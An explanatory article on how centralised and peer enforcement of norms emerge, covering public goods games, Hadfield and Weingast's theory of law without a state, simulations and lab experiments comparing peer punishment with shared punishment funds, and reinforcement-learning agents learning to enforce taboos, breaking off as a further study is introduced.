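# How Central and Peer Enforcement of Norms Emerge Among Learning Agents

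## What norms, sanctions and enforcement institutions are

Norm enforcement means getting the members of a group to keep its rules, mostly by penalising those who break them. In decentralised enforcement, the members themselves scold, fine, shun or retaliate against offenders. In centralised enforcement, they leave this to a body that acts for all of them, such as a common fund, a ruler or a regulator. Researchers study both arrangements in groups of artificial agents, which are computer programs that share a resource or a task and adjust their behaviour to one another. A simulated group has no history except what its designer gave it, so researchers can observe which arrangement arises and check how much of it the designer built in.

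A norm is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, backed by the group's sanctions. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, separate norms from private opinions by whether the classification is shared, meaning that any representative member of the community should be expected to judge the act the same way. A sanction is an action that makes another agent worse or better off in response to what it did. Praise and payment count as sanctions, though most of those discussed here are punishments.

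Some patterns of behaviour last without enforcement. If everyone drives on the right, a driver who switches to the left mainly endangers himself, so drivers keep to the right even without fines. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call such a pattern a convention. They reserve "norm" for mixed-motive situations, where an agent can gain at others' expense and social rewards and punishments are needed to maintain the pattern. They use "institution" more broadly, for the beliefs, norms and rules that determine the rules of the game for a group, from an unwritten custom to a supreme court.

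### The five jobs of enforcement

Enforcement consists of five jobs: saying what is forbidden, noticing violations, deciding whether the accused is guilty, punishing the guilty, and providing the resources for the other four. A group can centralise any one of these jobs and leave the rest dispersed. Medieval Iceland is the standard example of such a mixture.

| Job | With a centre | Dispersed | Medieval Iceland |
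|---|---|---|---|
| Saying what is forbidden | A legislature or chief announces rules | Members pick up a custom from one another | A lawspeaker declared the law; chieftains voted on it in a council |
| Detecting violations | Police patrol | Victims and bystanders keep watch | Private persons |
| Deciding guilt | A state court rules | Each member judges for itself | Private mediators and arbitrators in most disputes; otherwise courts whose judges the chieftains appointed |
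| Punishing | Officials fine or imprison | Members fine, shun or retaliate | The winner of the case, or someone the winner hired |
| Paying | Taxpayers | Each punisher bears its own costs | The winner of the case |

Iceland had no state for almost four centuries, from the arrival of Nordic settlers around 870 until the islanders submitted to the Norwegian king in 1264. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, cite it as a society with institutionalised law and distributed enforcement. The legal historian Gogłoza (2018) gives a slightly more complicated account in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*. The lawspeaker was the only public official on the island and had no executive powers, so detection must have fallen to private persons. The chieftains owned their seats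 in the council and could sell them or leave them to their heirs. A farmer could choose which chieftain to follow, within territorial limits. The system was therefore polycentric, with several centres of authority side by side.

Gogłoza also warns against admiring the Icelandic system too much. In the early twelfth century, about 4,560 farmers in a population of perhaps 60,000 had the full rights of freemen. Labourers attached to a household counted as followers of their master's chieftain and usually took no part in assemblies, and slaves had no political rights. The private persons who enforced the law in Iceland were therefore mostly property holders.

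Enforcement jobs can also move from one party to another. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of file-sharing networks, where users may at first refuse to send files to people who share nothing. A designer can later write the same rule into the network, so that the software does the punishing by slowing down service for anyone who does not contribute. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching unit on cooperation among AI systems, describes a proposal in which a government or similar body would run a register of agents' identities. The agents would do the sanctioning, by refusing to deal with anyone who has no verifiable identity or a bad record. The register gives central help with detection while punishment stays dispersed, so it makes little sense to ask whether such a system is "centralised" without saying which job is meant.

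### A public goods game in numbers

The last of the five jobs, paying, causes most of the trouble, and a small game shows why. In a public goods game the players' contributions are multiplied and shared equally, so that each player gains by letting others pay. (In its close relative, the commons game, agents harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much, and restraint takes the place of contribution.) Take seven players with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. If player *i* contributes *c<sub>i</sub>* tokens, that player ends the round with

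payoff<sub>i</sub> = 20 − *c<sub>i</sub>* + (1.6 / 7) × (sum of all seven contributions).

When a player contributes 20 tokens, the contribution grows to 32 in the pot, and the giver's one-seventh share of that is 4.57. The giver therefore loses 15.43 tokens, whatever the others do. But if all seven players give everything, the pot grows to 224 and each receives 32, compared with 20 if nobody gives. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is larger than one, so that the group gains from a contribution, and smaller than the number of players, so that the giver loses.

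If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other six contribute theirs, the pot comes to 192 and each player's share is 27.43. The six contributors each end with 27.43, and the free-rider ends with 47.43, which is 15.43 more than the player would have had by contributing.

Suppose next that players may punish after seeing the contributions, and that each token spent on punishment removes three from its target. Five tokens take away 15 and leave the free-rider with 32.43, still slightly more than the 32 a contributor earns in a fully cooperative group. Six take away 18 and leave 29.43, which makes free-riding unprofitable. Those six tokens are a small expense for the group, since every member loses 12 when cooperation collapses.

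This form of enforcement is peer punishment, in which each agent decides for itself whom to punish and pays the cost. If the game ends after this round, punishing gains the punisher nothing, because the contributions are already in. A player who cares only about tokens therefore won't punish, and a free-rider who foresees this won't be deterred. If the game continues, punishment can recover its cost. A free-rider who starts contributing adds 4.57 tokens to every player's share in each later round, so a single player who buys all six tokens of punishment recovers the expense by the second of those rounds. But the other five contributors gain the same 4.57 tokens per round without paying anything. Each of the six wants the free-rider punished but would prefer that one of the others do it, and if they all wait for that, nobody punishes.

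An agent that follows the norm but leaves the burden of enforcing it to others is a second-order free-rider. It is harder to condemn than the player who kept the 20 tokens, since it has contributed in full, but it can still bring down cooperation. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) describe why people punish wrongs done to others, at a loss to themselves and for no direct benefit, as a fundamental puzzle in the study of human origins.

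One way to keep agents from leaving punishment to others is to punish those who fail to punish, but this also lowers the punisher's own payoff, and someone must then monitor whether agents do it. Another is to take the decision to punish away from individual contributors. Under pool punishment, agents contribute in advance to a shared fund that punishes offenders. Under a central enforcer, one agent or body punishes on behalf of the group. In both cases, each contributor may still prefer that others support the fund or the enforcer.

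There is one exception, which arises when every punisher is indispensable. Suppose a player is sure that the five other contributors will spend exactly one token each, and that the free-rider will reform only if a sixth is spent. That player's token returns 4.57 in the next round, so spending it is the selfish choice and second-order free-riding is no longer attractive.

### Law without a central enforcer

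Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Weingast, a political scientist, built a theory of legal order on a situation of this kind. They disputed the assumption that law exists only where a central authority can punish, which *Law without the State* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2013) attributes to most social scientists. The formal model in *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) has one seller and two buyers. The buyers pay in advance every period, and the seller occasionally has an opportunity to cheat one of them and save the cost of delivery. There are no police, so a buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to buy for a period.

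Some invented figures show how the model works. Let the price be 10 and the cost of delivery 5, and let everyone value a gain in the next period at 0.9 of the same gain today. Cheating saves the seller 5. Losing one buyer for a period costs the seller 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 4.5, so a lone boycott does not deter. Losing both costs 9, which does. In general, with price *P*, delivery cost *c* and discount factor *δ*, a boycott works only if both buyers join whenever

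*δP* / (1 + *δ*) < *c* < 2*δP* / (1 + 2*δ*).

With the figures above, the limits are 4.74 and 6.43.

The buyers cannot confer, and they disagree about what counts as cheating. A late crate may ruin one of them and make no difference to the other. So even a buyer who is willing to boycott cannot tell when the other will. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is a classification institution, a recognised source of rulings on what counts as a violation, regardless of who does the punishing. It may be a court, a guild, a group of elders or a lawspeaker. Both buyers consult it and know that the other does too, so both know when to boycott. Sarkar and colleagues make the general point that punishment by third parties turns a problem of cooperation into one of coordination. When players meet repeatedly and are patient enough, many punishment schemes could sustain cooperation, and the difficulty is settling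 on the same one.

Buyers who know when to boycott still need a reason to do it, because boycotting means giving up a purchase. Buyer B boycotts a seller who wronged buyer A in order to keep its own protection. If B goes on trading, A infers that the common rulings no longer suit B and that B will not help in future. A then stops boycotting too, and the seller can cheat them both.

Suppose the goods are worth 15 to a buyer, and the seller has a chance to cheat that buyer in one period out of five. An unprotected purchase is then worth 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2 on average, and a protected one 5. By staying away once, B gives up 2 and gains 3 in every later period. On these figures B should join once the common rulings cover about 7 per cent of the wrongs B minds, so the bargain can benefit B even if the rulings match B's own sense of right and wrong rather badly. Buyer A, who has to start the boycott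 and stay away for two periods, needs about 16 per cent, and more if B might not follow.

Hadfield and Weingast start from the buyers' need to predict one another and derive features of law that lawyers usually defend on moral grounds. Rulings must be public, clear and consistent with one another. They must be stable, because a buyer who joins a boycott takes a loss now for benefits that come later. They must also be general, since no code can list every future dispute and people with a novel grievance need a way to argue their case. Most importantly, the rulings must serve everyone whose help is necessary for punishment. If two members of an elite can deter the seller on their own, the model does not require the law to protect a peasant. The Icelandic figures fit that reading fairly well.

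The theory depends heavily on each buyer being indispensable. If there are three buyers and two are enough for a boycott, any one of them can keep shopping and leave the boycott to the others, which brings back the second-order free-rider problem. Game theorists usually solve this by having buyers punish those who break a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast reject that solution because they see no reason outside the theory why anyone would carry out such punishments. They also don't address where classification institutions come from or how the first boycotter selects one. They do show that a central institution for declaring rules can work without a central institution for punishing violations. They also suggest that the rule of law is unlikely to be feasible where a state agency does all the enforcing, but this remains a conjecture because their model has no such agency.

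### How the two kinds of agent act and learn

Unlike the buyers in that model, simulated agents do not reason perfectly about one another's beliefs. The two kinds relevant here make decisions in very different ways.

A reinforcement learner is an agent that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which may be negative. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, is encoded in the weights of a neural network. A learning algorithm gradually adjusts those weights to increase the expected sum of future rewards, with distant rewards counting for less. In the foraging game of Köster and colleagues, the agents see coloured pixels on a grid. They can move, turn and fire a beam that takes reward from another agent, and they start with no notion of a rule or a punishment.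 They have to learn to see and steer before they can learn to aim the beam, and others can learn to avoid forbidden food only when some agents aim it reliably. "Learning" here means a lasting change in the weights over many repetitions of the game. The main difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions caused a delayed reward or loss. Punishment makes this difficult because the punisher loses reward immediately, while the better behaviour of others comes later.

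A language-model agent uses a large language model to make decisions from a prompt and a memory. The model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and that text includes material about fines, courts and free-riders. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual parts around the model: a profile that gives the agent a role, a memory, a planning method, and a set of actions. On each turn, a program puts the role, the remembered events and the current situation into a prompt, then converts the model's answer into a move, such as a contribution of 12 tokens. "Learning" in this setting mostly means that the prompt has changed. A note that player 4 gave nothing last round can alter the next decision immediately, but it stops having an effect once it drops out of the prompt. The model's weights stay the same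 unless someone fine-tunes it, that is, trains it further on new material, which is expensive. If an agent punishes a free-rider in round one, that behaviour comes from its training text and instructions, because it has no experience of the game yet.

### Supplied, chosen, created

Reports of agents "developing norms" can differ greatly in how much the agents did. An institution is *supplied* if the experimenter imposes it, *chosen* if the agents pick it from a menu, and *created* if they build it themselves. These labels apply to each of the five jobs separately.

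In the game of Köster and colleagues, the environment decides which berries are forbidden and changes the colour of any agent that eats one, so the experimenters supplied the rule, the detection and the verdict. They also supplied a reward for hitting a marked agent, which removes the second-order problem. That left the agents to learn how to punish and when to comply. Köster and colleagues write that they did not model the emergence of the rules. In Hadfield and Weingast's theory, by contrast, the first boycotter names one of several available sources of rulings, so the classification institution is chosen, but the theory takes the available sources as given.

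In an experiment by Sarkar and colleagues, a language-model agent enters an orchard where several institutions issue rulings about harvesting, and it has to find out which institution the other agents obey. The experimenters programmed those other agents in advance, so the newcomer recognises an existing authority, which is a useful skill, but the group never chooses one for itself.

Creation is also a matter of degree. Agents that write their own rules can still use only the actions their designer gave them. If none of those actions takes tokens from another player, the agents can write a fine into their rules but can't collect it.

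## Peer punishment against a shared punishment fund

Theorists test whether peer punishment or a shared fund copes better with second-order free-riders by simulating both in one population whose members copy each other. Each player in these imitation models follows a fixed strategy, but occasionally compares its earnings with another player's and tends to switch to that player's strategy if the other player earned more. These players are much simpler than reinforcement learners or language-model agents. They do not plan, so a form of punishment spreads only by luck or if the players who use it earn more than the rest.

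Much of the later work builds on the model in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010). In the main simulation, groups of five form at random from a population of 100. Each player who joins a group can contribute one unit, which the game triples and divides among the other four. Contributors get nothing back from their own unit, so the temptation to free-ride is a little stronger than in an ordinary public goods game.

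### What each strategy earns

A defector joins the group and contributes nothing. A plain cooperator contributes but never punishes. A peer punisher contributes and then pays 0.7 for every defector in the group, and each defector loses 0.7 for every peer punisher. A pool punisher contributes and also pays 0.7 into a fund before play begins, whether or not anyone will defect. Each defector then loses 0.7 for every pool punisher in the group. Players may also stay out of the game and earn 1.

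If *k* of the other four players contribute, and the group contains *d* defectors, *w* peer punishers and *v* pool punishers, the payoffs are:

- plain cooperator: 3*k*/4 − 1
- peer punisher: 3*k*/4 − 1 − 0.7*d*
- pool punisher: 3*k*/4 − 1 − 0.7
- defector: 3*k*/4 − 0.7(*w* + *v*)

| Strategy | No defectors | One defector | Two defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperator | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Peer punisher | 2 | 0.55 | −0.9 |
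| Pool punisher | 1.3 | 0.55 | −0.2 |
| Defector, if nobody punishes | – | 3 | 2.25 |
| Defector, if all contributors punish | – | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The column without defectors matters most, because successful enforcement leads to a group with none. A peer punisher then has nobody to punish and earns 2, the same as a plain cooperator. A pool punisher earns 1.3, because it pays the fee even when nobody defects. On these figures the fund looks unsustainable, since any pool punisher could gain 0.7 by no longer paying.

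That changes with second-order punishment, in which the fund also fines those who contribute to the group but not to the fund. A plain cooperator among four pool punishers earns 2 − 4 × 0.7 = −0.8, while the pool punishers earn 1.3. A peer punisher in the same position pays the same fines, because it has not paid into the fund either.

### Why the fund needs to fine those who do not pay

When player *i* compares itself with player *j*, it copies *j* with probability

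1 / (1 + exp[−*s*(*P<sub>j</sub>* − *P<sub>i</sub>*)]),

where the *P*s are the two players' average payoffs and *s* measures how closely players attend to the difference. If *s* is 0, they toss a coin. If *s* is 1, a player who earns 0.7 less than the other switches about 67 per cent of the time, and if *s* is 10, almost always. Occasionally a player also tries a strategy at random. Sigmund and colleagues solved the model for the case in which players always copy the better earner and random trials are very rare, and their simulations gave similar results over a wider range.

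Without punishment, the population cycles between cooperating, defecting and staying out. Defectors exploit plain cooperators and replace them. Once everyone defects, the game yields nothing, so players do better to stay out and earn 1. A lone player who then wants to contribute finds no partner and also earns 1, and so may survive by chance until another contributor joins. The two then earn 2 each, and others copy them. Punishers begin to spread in the same way. If players cannot stay out, defectors take over for good under either form of punishment.

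When players can opt out and peer punishment is the only form available, peer punishers make up the population about 94 per cent of the time. When the only form is a fund that doesn't punish players who don't pay into it, pool punishers make up the population one-seventh of the time. Sigmund and colleagues derived a formula for the case where the two forms compete and the fund spares these non-payers. In a population of 100, it shows peer punishers making up the population about 95 per cent of the time and pool punishers 0.3 per cent. If the fund also fines non-payers, pool punishers make up the population permanently.

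The fund replaces peer punishment indirectly. A single pool punisher who appears among peer punishers earns less than they do and disappears. But when everyone cooperates, plain cooperators earn as much as peer punishers, so copying between them is random and plain cooperators can spread by chance. In a population of 100, about one random trial in 400 ends with them replacing all the peer punishers. Defectors then invade, players withdraw, and the cycle starts again. Each time players return to the game, the fund and peer punishment are equally likely to be the strategy that spreads. If the fund fines non-payers, no other strategy can replace it in this limiting case once it has spread.

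Punishing players who fail to punish does not solve the problem for peer punishers, because they can recognise such players only when a defector has been spared, and a fully cooperative group has no defectors. With a shared fund, a player who has not contributed is visible even when everyone cooperates. This makes the population more stable, but its members earn only 1.3 each, whereas peer punishers would earn 2.

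Players in this model can choose the fund as one of five strategies, but Sigmund and colleagues built in the fund itself, the size of the fines, flawless detection and, most importantly, the rule that not paying counts as an offence. They acknowledge that they did not specify how a fund is set up or who would police its enforcers. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, object that this makes the explanation circular, because the fund can fine non-payers only if people already regard non-payment as wrong, and that attitude is part of what the theory ought to explain. They suggest, without offering a model, that the first punishers pick on an outcast and that bystanders conclude afterwards that the victim must have broken a rule.

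### Metanorms and their collapse

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod tried to sustain a norm through peer punishment without a fund. In his norms game, 20 players differ in boldness (how readily they cheat) and vengefulness (how readily they punish cheating they see). Cheating gains a player 3 points and takes 1 from everyone else. Punishment takes 9 points from the cheater and 2 from the punisher. Players with high scores leave more copies of themselves in the next generation. Because punishers lose points, vengefulness tends to decline, and boldness then returns.

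Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm that requires people to punish those who let an offence pass. The point values stayed the same, so a player could lose 9 points for overlooking a cheat but lost only 2 for punishing one. With this addition, the norm against cheating took hold in his simulations. The result depended largely on Axelrod's decision to have a single trait govern both punishing cheats and punishing the lenient, so an agent couldn't do one without the other. Evolution could change the strength of the players' two traits, but not this link.

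Axelrod's runs lasted 100 generations. Researchers who later ran the model for much longer found that the norm could become established and then collapse. This is probably partly because vengefulness brings no advantage while nobody cheats, so peer punishment slowly declines. The model also gives its agents implausible knowledge. They can copy one another's private strategies and punish a player for overlooking an offence that they did not see themselves. One proposed repair replaces the copying with learning from experience, and lets agents punish a lenient player only if they witnessed the original offence. These changes make the model easier to apply to an online network or an electronic market, where no participant sees everything.

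Sasaki and colleagues conclude from the leak that, oddly, peer punishment may last longer if a few free-riders survive, because occasional offences reveal who punishes and who only benefits from others' punishing.

### Neighbours on a grid

In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, any player can meet any other. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, gave each player a fixed place on a square grid. Each player takes part in five five-player games, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours, and copies only those neighbours. Players cannot opt out of the games, and they are not fined for failing to punish. The fund also works differently. One pool punisher in a group is enough to impose the full fine, and additional ones do not increase it, while fines from peer punishers still add up.

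Szolnoki and colleagues tested two versions of peer punishment. In the "hard" version, one act of peer punishment costs as much as a pool punisher's entire fee and takes as much from the defector as the fund does. In the "weak" version, both amounts are a quarter as large. They ran both versions with contributions multiplied by 2, 3.5 and 3.8.

In the hard version, pool punishers died out at all three multipliers, although peer punishers beside several defectors gave up far more payoff than pool punishers did. Peer punishers form compact colonies, and several of them can fine a defector at the colony's edge at once. The grid also weakens second-order free-riders, the plain cooperators who leave punishment to others. In a mixed population, they benefit from punishers everywhere, but on a grid they often form patches of their own and have to face defectors without help. *Statistical physics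 of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) describes the underlying effect, in which cooperators inside a cluster meet mostly other cooperators, so defectors can exploit only those at the edge.

Plain cooperators can still weaken peer punishment. With a multiplier of 2 and a punishment cost of 0.8, peer punishers on their own push defectors back once the fine exceeds about 1. But punishing greatly reduces a player's payoff at the frontier with defectors, so punishers there gain by becoming plain cooperators. The plain cooperators spread along the frontier in a layer one player thick, which defectors then break through. As a result, peer punishers survive only if the fine is above 1.48, and they take over the whole grid only if it is above 2.10.

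The weak version produced more varied outcomes. Pool punishers could survive where the fee was low, and with a multiplier of 3.8 and a fee of 0.005 they displaced both plain cooperators and peer punishers over a range of fines. Elsewhere the two forms of punishment undermined each other. With a multiplier of 2 and a fee of 0.1, all four strategies coexisted at some fines between 0.8 and 1, but only defectors remained at a slightly higher fine. A large enough block of pool punishers could have driven those defectors out. But a single peer punisher or plain cooperator inside the block earns more than its neighbours because it doesn't pay the fee, so its strategy spreads by imitation and takes over the block. Peer punishers are too weak to resist defectors at that fine, so the defectors return. Above a fine of about 0.98, peer punishers can beat defectors without the fund, and they take over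 the whole grid.

These findings conflict less with those of Sigmund and colleagues than they appear to. Szolnoki and colleagues left out fines for non-payers, and without such fines peer punishers win in the mixed population as well. They therefore did not test the one case in which the fund wins. The real difference is that cooperation survives on a grid even though everyone has to play, because cooperators can survive in clusters. In the mixed population, players can rebuild cooperation only after withdrawing from the game.

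A shared fund can also survive on the grid without second-order punishment. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, left out peer punishers and found that the remaining three strategies could coexist indefinitely in a cycle. Pool punishers displace defectors, plain cooperators displace pool punishers, and defectors displace plain cooperators. In this cycle, a higher fine reduces the number of pool punishers because it holds back the defectors that would otherwise limit the plain cooperators.

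Small simulations of the four-strategy model can give misleading results. In one setting, most runs from a random start ended with only defectors or only pool punishers, even with 25 million players. Szolnoki and colleagues had to build the starting pattern by hand to show that a mixture of defectors, plain cooperators and pool punishers was more stable than either of those outcomes.

### Authorities who produce nothing

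*Cooperation, punishment, emergence of government and the tragedy of authorities* (Vilela Mendes and Aguirre, 2009) models enforcers who only enforce, unlike pool punishers, who also contribute to the group. The population starts with 20 members, of whom 70 per cent are reciprocators, who work and punish shirkers, and 30 per cent are self-regarding agents, who shirk as much as they think they can get away with. The population grows when its members do well. As it grows, reciprocators become less likely to catch a shirker, because members of a large group cannot all watch each other.

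At first the reciprocators limited shirking and the group prospered. Its growth then weakened their control, shirking spread, output fell and the group collapsed. In a second run, Vilela Mendes and Aguirre introduced authorities when the share of reciprocators fell below one half. They capped the authorities at 20 per cent of the population and stopped further growth. Shirking declined, the reciprocators recovered and average welfare settled at a high level.

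Without the cap on their number, the authorities kept multiplying until the group collapsed again. Each worker produces 2 units at a personal cost of 1. If nobody shirks, everyone receives an equal share and authorities make up 20 per cent of the population, output is 1.6 per head, so a worker nets 0.6 and an authority 1.6. Being an authority is more attractive once shirking stops, because there is nobody to punish and the role has no cost. When authorities reach half the population, output is 1 per head and workers net nothing. A similar collapse followed when the number of authorities stayed capped but their share of the goods could grow.

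The agents in the model do not set up a government themselves, despite the phrase "emergence of government" in the title. The modellers decided when authorities would appear, made their punishments nearly three times as severe as the reciprocators', and imposed the cap that kept authorities useful. Only the relative numbers of the three types came from the agents' own success and failure. The result is still a useful contrast to the imitation models, in which the fund cannot grow or pay itself more, but it depends on the extreme assumption that authorities face no checks at all once the cap is gone.

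### What people choose

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the predictions of Sigmund and colleagues on volunteers who played for money in groups of five. In each round, a player could stay out and earn €0.40, or join and decide whether to contribute €0.50. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 3.1 and divided them among all who had joined. Peer punishment cost the punisher €0.50 per offender and took €1.00 from each offender. Paying into the fund, which the instructions called "police", cost €0.50 a round, and every offender lost €1.00 for each player who had paid.

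Six groups had only peer punishment, six had only the fund and eight had both. After practice games, each group played ten rounds in which only non-contributors faced punishment, then fifteen in which cooperators who did not punish faced it too. In the groups with both options, a majority paid for the fund in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, and at most two players used peer punishment in any of these rounds. As in the model, use of the fund rose sharply once non-payers faced fines. Contrary to the model, people already used the fund slightly more than peer punishment before that.

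Stability again reduced earnings. Each player earns €1.05 a round if all five contribute and nobody pays for punishment, but only €0.55 if all five also pay for the police, which is not much more than they could get by staying out. Average earnings fell significantly when the second-order fines began, by about a third in the groups that had only the fund.

"Prefer" is a strong word for what these players did, because once three others are paying into the fund, a player who refuses saves €0.50 and loses €3.00, so paying is hardly a free choice. The comparison also favours the fund, because players pay into it every round but use peer punishment only after someone has offended, so low use of peer punishment may mean only that everyone behaved. The experimenters also supplied the second-order fines themselves, always in the later rounds, so practice could account for part of the change.

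Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, let students avoid the fund's fines by choosing another option. They divided 238 students into 18 groups of 12 to 14 and ran the experiment for 50 rounds. Before each round, every student chose between a game without punishment, one with peer punishment, one with a fund, and no game at all. Students played only with those who had made the same choice, as in a similar earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. In nine groups the fund fined only non-contributors, and in the other nine it also fined those who did not pay into the fund.

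Most players settled on the fund in six of the nine groups where it fined non-payers, and in none of the other groups. The share of players who chose it rose from 36 to 63 per cent where it fined non-payers and fell from 31 to 19 per cent where it did not. This is better evidence of a preference than the result of Traulsen and colleagues, because players who disliked the fund could leave it for a game with peer punishment. It also supports the model's account of learning. Players had 15 seconds to decide, and about 70 per cent of their switches were to a strategy that was earning more at the time.

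But peer punishment lasted better than the model predicts. Three groups in each set settled on it. In the groups where the fund fined non-payers, only 9 per cent of decisions in the peer-punishment game were to punish, yet free-riding there stayed at 16 per cent. Average earnings in that game were almost the same as under the fund. The design probably helped, because Zhang and colleagues did not let players retaliate against punishers or punish people who had contributed. Both happen in other experiments and make peer punishment more destructive.

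Other results favour peer punishment more clearly. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *State or Nature*, had people vote between formal sanctions, whose terms the group set itself, and informal ones, which members imposed on each other. Formal sanctions were popular and efficient when they carried no up-front cost, but informal sanctions were more popular and more efficient when there was such a cost. According to Zhang and colleagues, these formal schemes did not punish people for failing to support them, so the result fits the theory, which predicts that peer punishment wins in such cases. Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, found that peer punishment can work well with little punishing if people can move between groups and have a chance to agree on what is appropriate.

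In all these experiments, someone other than the players decided whether the fund would fine non-payers. In *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) let the players decide. Students in 25 groups of five chose between an authority that punished only free-riders and one that also punished non-payers. Peer punishment was not available. In ten groups, each student could switch authorities every round. In the other fifteen, the students voted once, and the majority's choice bound everyone for 15 rounds.

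Twelve of the fifteen voting groups chose the stricter authority. Among the ten groups whose members could move freely, only two began with at least half their members under it, although all ten had earned more under such an authority in earlier rounds. The share of players choosing it in these groups rose from about 20 per cent in the first five rounds to 55 per cent in the last five. Overall, the voting groups earned €0.86 per player per round, while the groups with free movement earned €0.64. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that a binding vote makes people think further ahead and lets them accept a restriction on themselves in exchange for the same restriction on everyone else. In questionnaires, players who could move freely said they had hoped everyone would play fair without an authority, but this rarely happened.

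The stricter authority raised earnings in this experiment but lowered them in the one by Traulsen and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from the price of the fund. Traulsen and colleagues charged every payer €0.50. Hilbe and colleagues charged each payer €0.05 plus an equal share of a fixed €0.50, so five taxpayers paid €0.15 each and kept €0.90 of the possible €1.05. Whether a central fund is worth its cost therefore depends heavily on how that cost grows with the number of payers, which the experimenters set in advance in both studies.

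## Reinforcement learners that punish one another

In the imitation models, a player learns to punish in a single step, by copying someone who earns more, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover punishment by trial and error. In the early 2020s, two experiments at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed how groups of reinforcement learners can learn to enforce rules. Köster and colleagues gave their agents a rule and had them learn to enforce it. An overlapping team then gave its agents no rule, so they had to work one out from a public record of who had punished whom.

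### The berry taboo

In Köster and colleagues' experiment, each population had 12 learners, eight of which foraged at a time on a small grid for 1,000 steps. Berries of 24 colours grew back so quickly that the agents hardly had to compete for them. Each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but an agent that ate it could not detect any effect for 100 steps. After that, every further berry gave the agent only 1 point.

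The delay made the poison very hard to identify. By the time the rewards fell, the agent had eaten other berries, and any of them might have been the cause. The agents also discounted the future by 1 per cent per step, so a loss 100 steps away counted only about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

Agents could fire a beam at one another. When a beam hit, the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If a taboo was in force, any agent that ate a forbidden berry was marked by a change of colour that the others could see but it could not. An agent that hit a marked one received an extra 35 points, and the mark disappeared.

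| Target of the hit | Punisher | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Hitting an offender therefore earned an agent almost as many points as eating four healthy berries. A hit on anyone else lost it 20 points, so punishing raised an agent's score only if more than 57 per cent of its hits landed on marked targets. Every hit, even on a marked target, lowered the group's total. A taboo could therefore raise that total only if it prevented enough poisoning to make up for the points lost through punishment.

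Köster and colleagues compared separate populations under three conditions: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and one harmless berry. They call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule".

The agents learned in a fixed order. They first stopped shooting at unmarked agents, which only cost them points. Then they hit marked agents more often as their aim improved. They ate fewer forbidden berries only after that, and punishment declined because there were fewer offenders.

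Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. A taboo solved this problem by replacing a slow, obscure penalty with one that came sooner and was easier to trace, so agents could learn to avoid the poison without understanding it. Köster and colleagues compare this to the custom of cooking maize with ash in parts of Latin America. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents the serious disease pellagra, but people who follow the custom generally explain it as tradition.

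### Why a pointless rule helped

Populations with the silly rule at first ate more forbidden berries and punished more often than populations with one taboo, as one would expect with twice as many taboos. But their violations then fell faster and to a lower level, and they were also better at avoiding the poison.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the study, attributes this to practice. Agents need many attempts to learn to punish, and a second taboo gives them more offenders to practise on. Both offences produced the same mark and the same payoff, so learning to punish one also helped an agent punish the other. What agents learned with two taboos also seems to have lasted. Some populations with a single taboo, but none with two, went back to shooting at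 innocent agents after learning not to.

The gain in total reward was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a clear advantage for the silly rule in the third and fourth. By the end of training the advantage had disappeared, although agents trained with the silly rule still avoided poison better. One likely reason is that the group kept giving up reward to punish agents for eating a harmless berry. Another is that some agents may have avoided poison by moving more slowly, which also meant eating less.

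The benefit tended to be larger with more players, more berry colours or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though none of these trends was smooth. These trends fit the explanation from practice fairly well. On a crowded grid, players have more chances to see and reach an offender, and enforcing a rule is more likely to be worth the effort where individuals can't solve the problem alone.

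Classification in this experiment was fully central, while punishment was dispersed among the agents, who learned it. Because the environment rewarded agents for each hit on an offender, they had a reason to compete for the chance to punish rather than leave it to others.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, add that the game contains no social dilemma. Berries were plentiful and the poison harmed only the agent that ate it, so following the useful taboo was in each agent's own interest. The experiment is good evidence about how agents learn to enforce a rule, but little evidence about why they would do so when enforcement leaves them worse off.

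### Learning the rule from a public record

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) removed the list of forbidden acts in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, so no act was wrong until the agents began to punish it.

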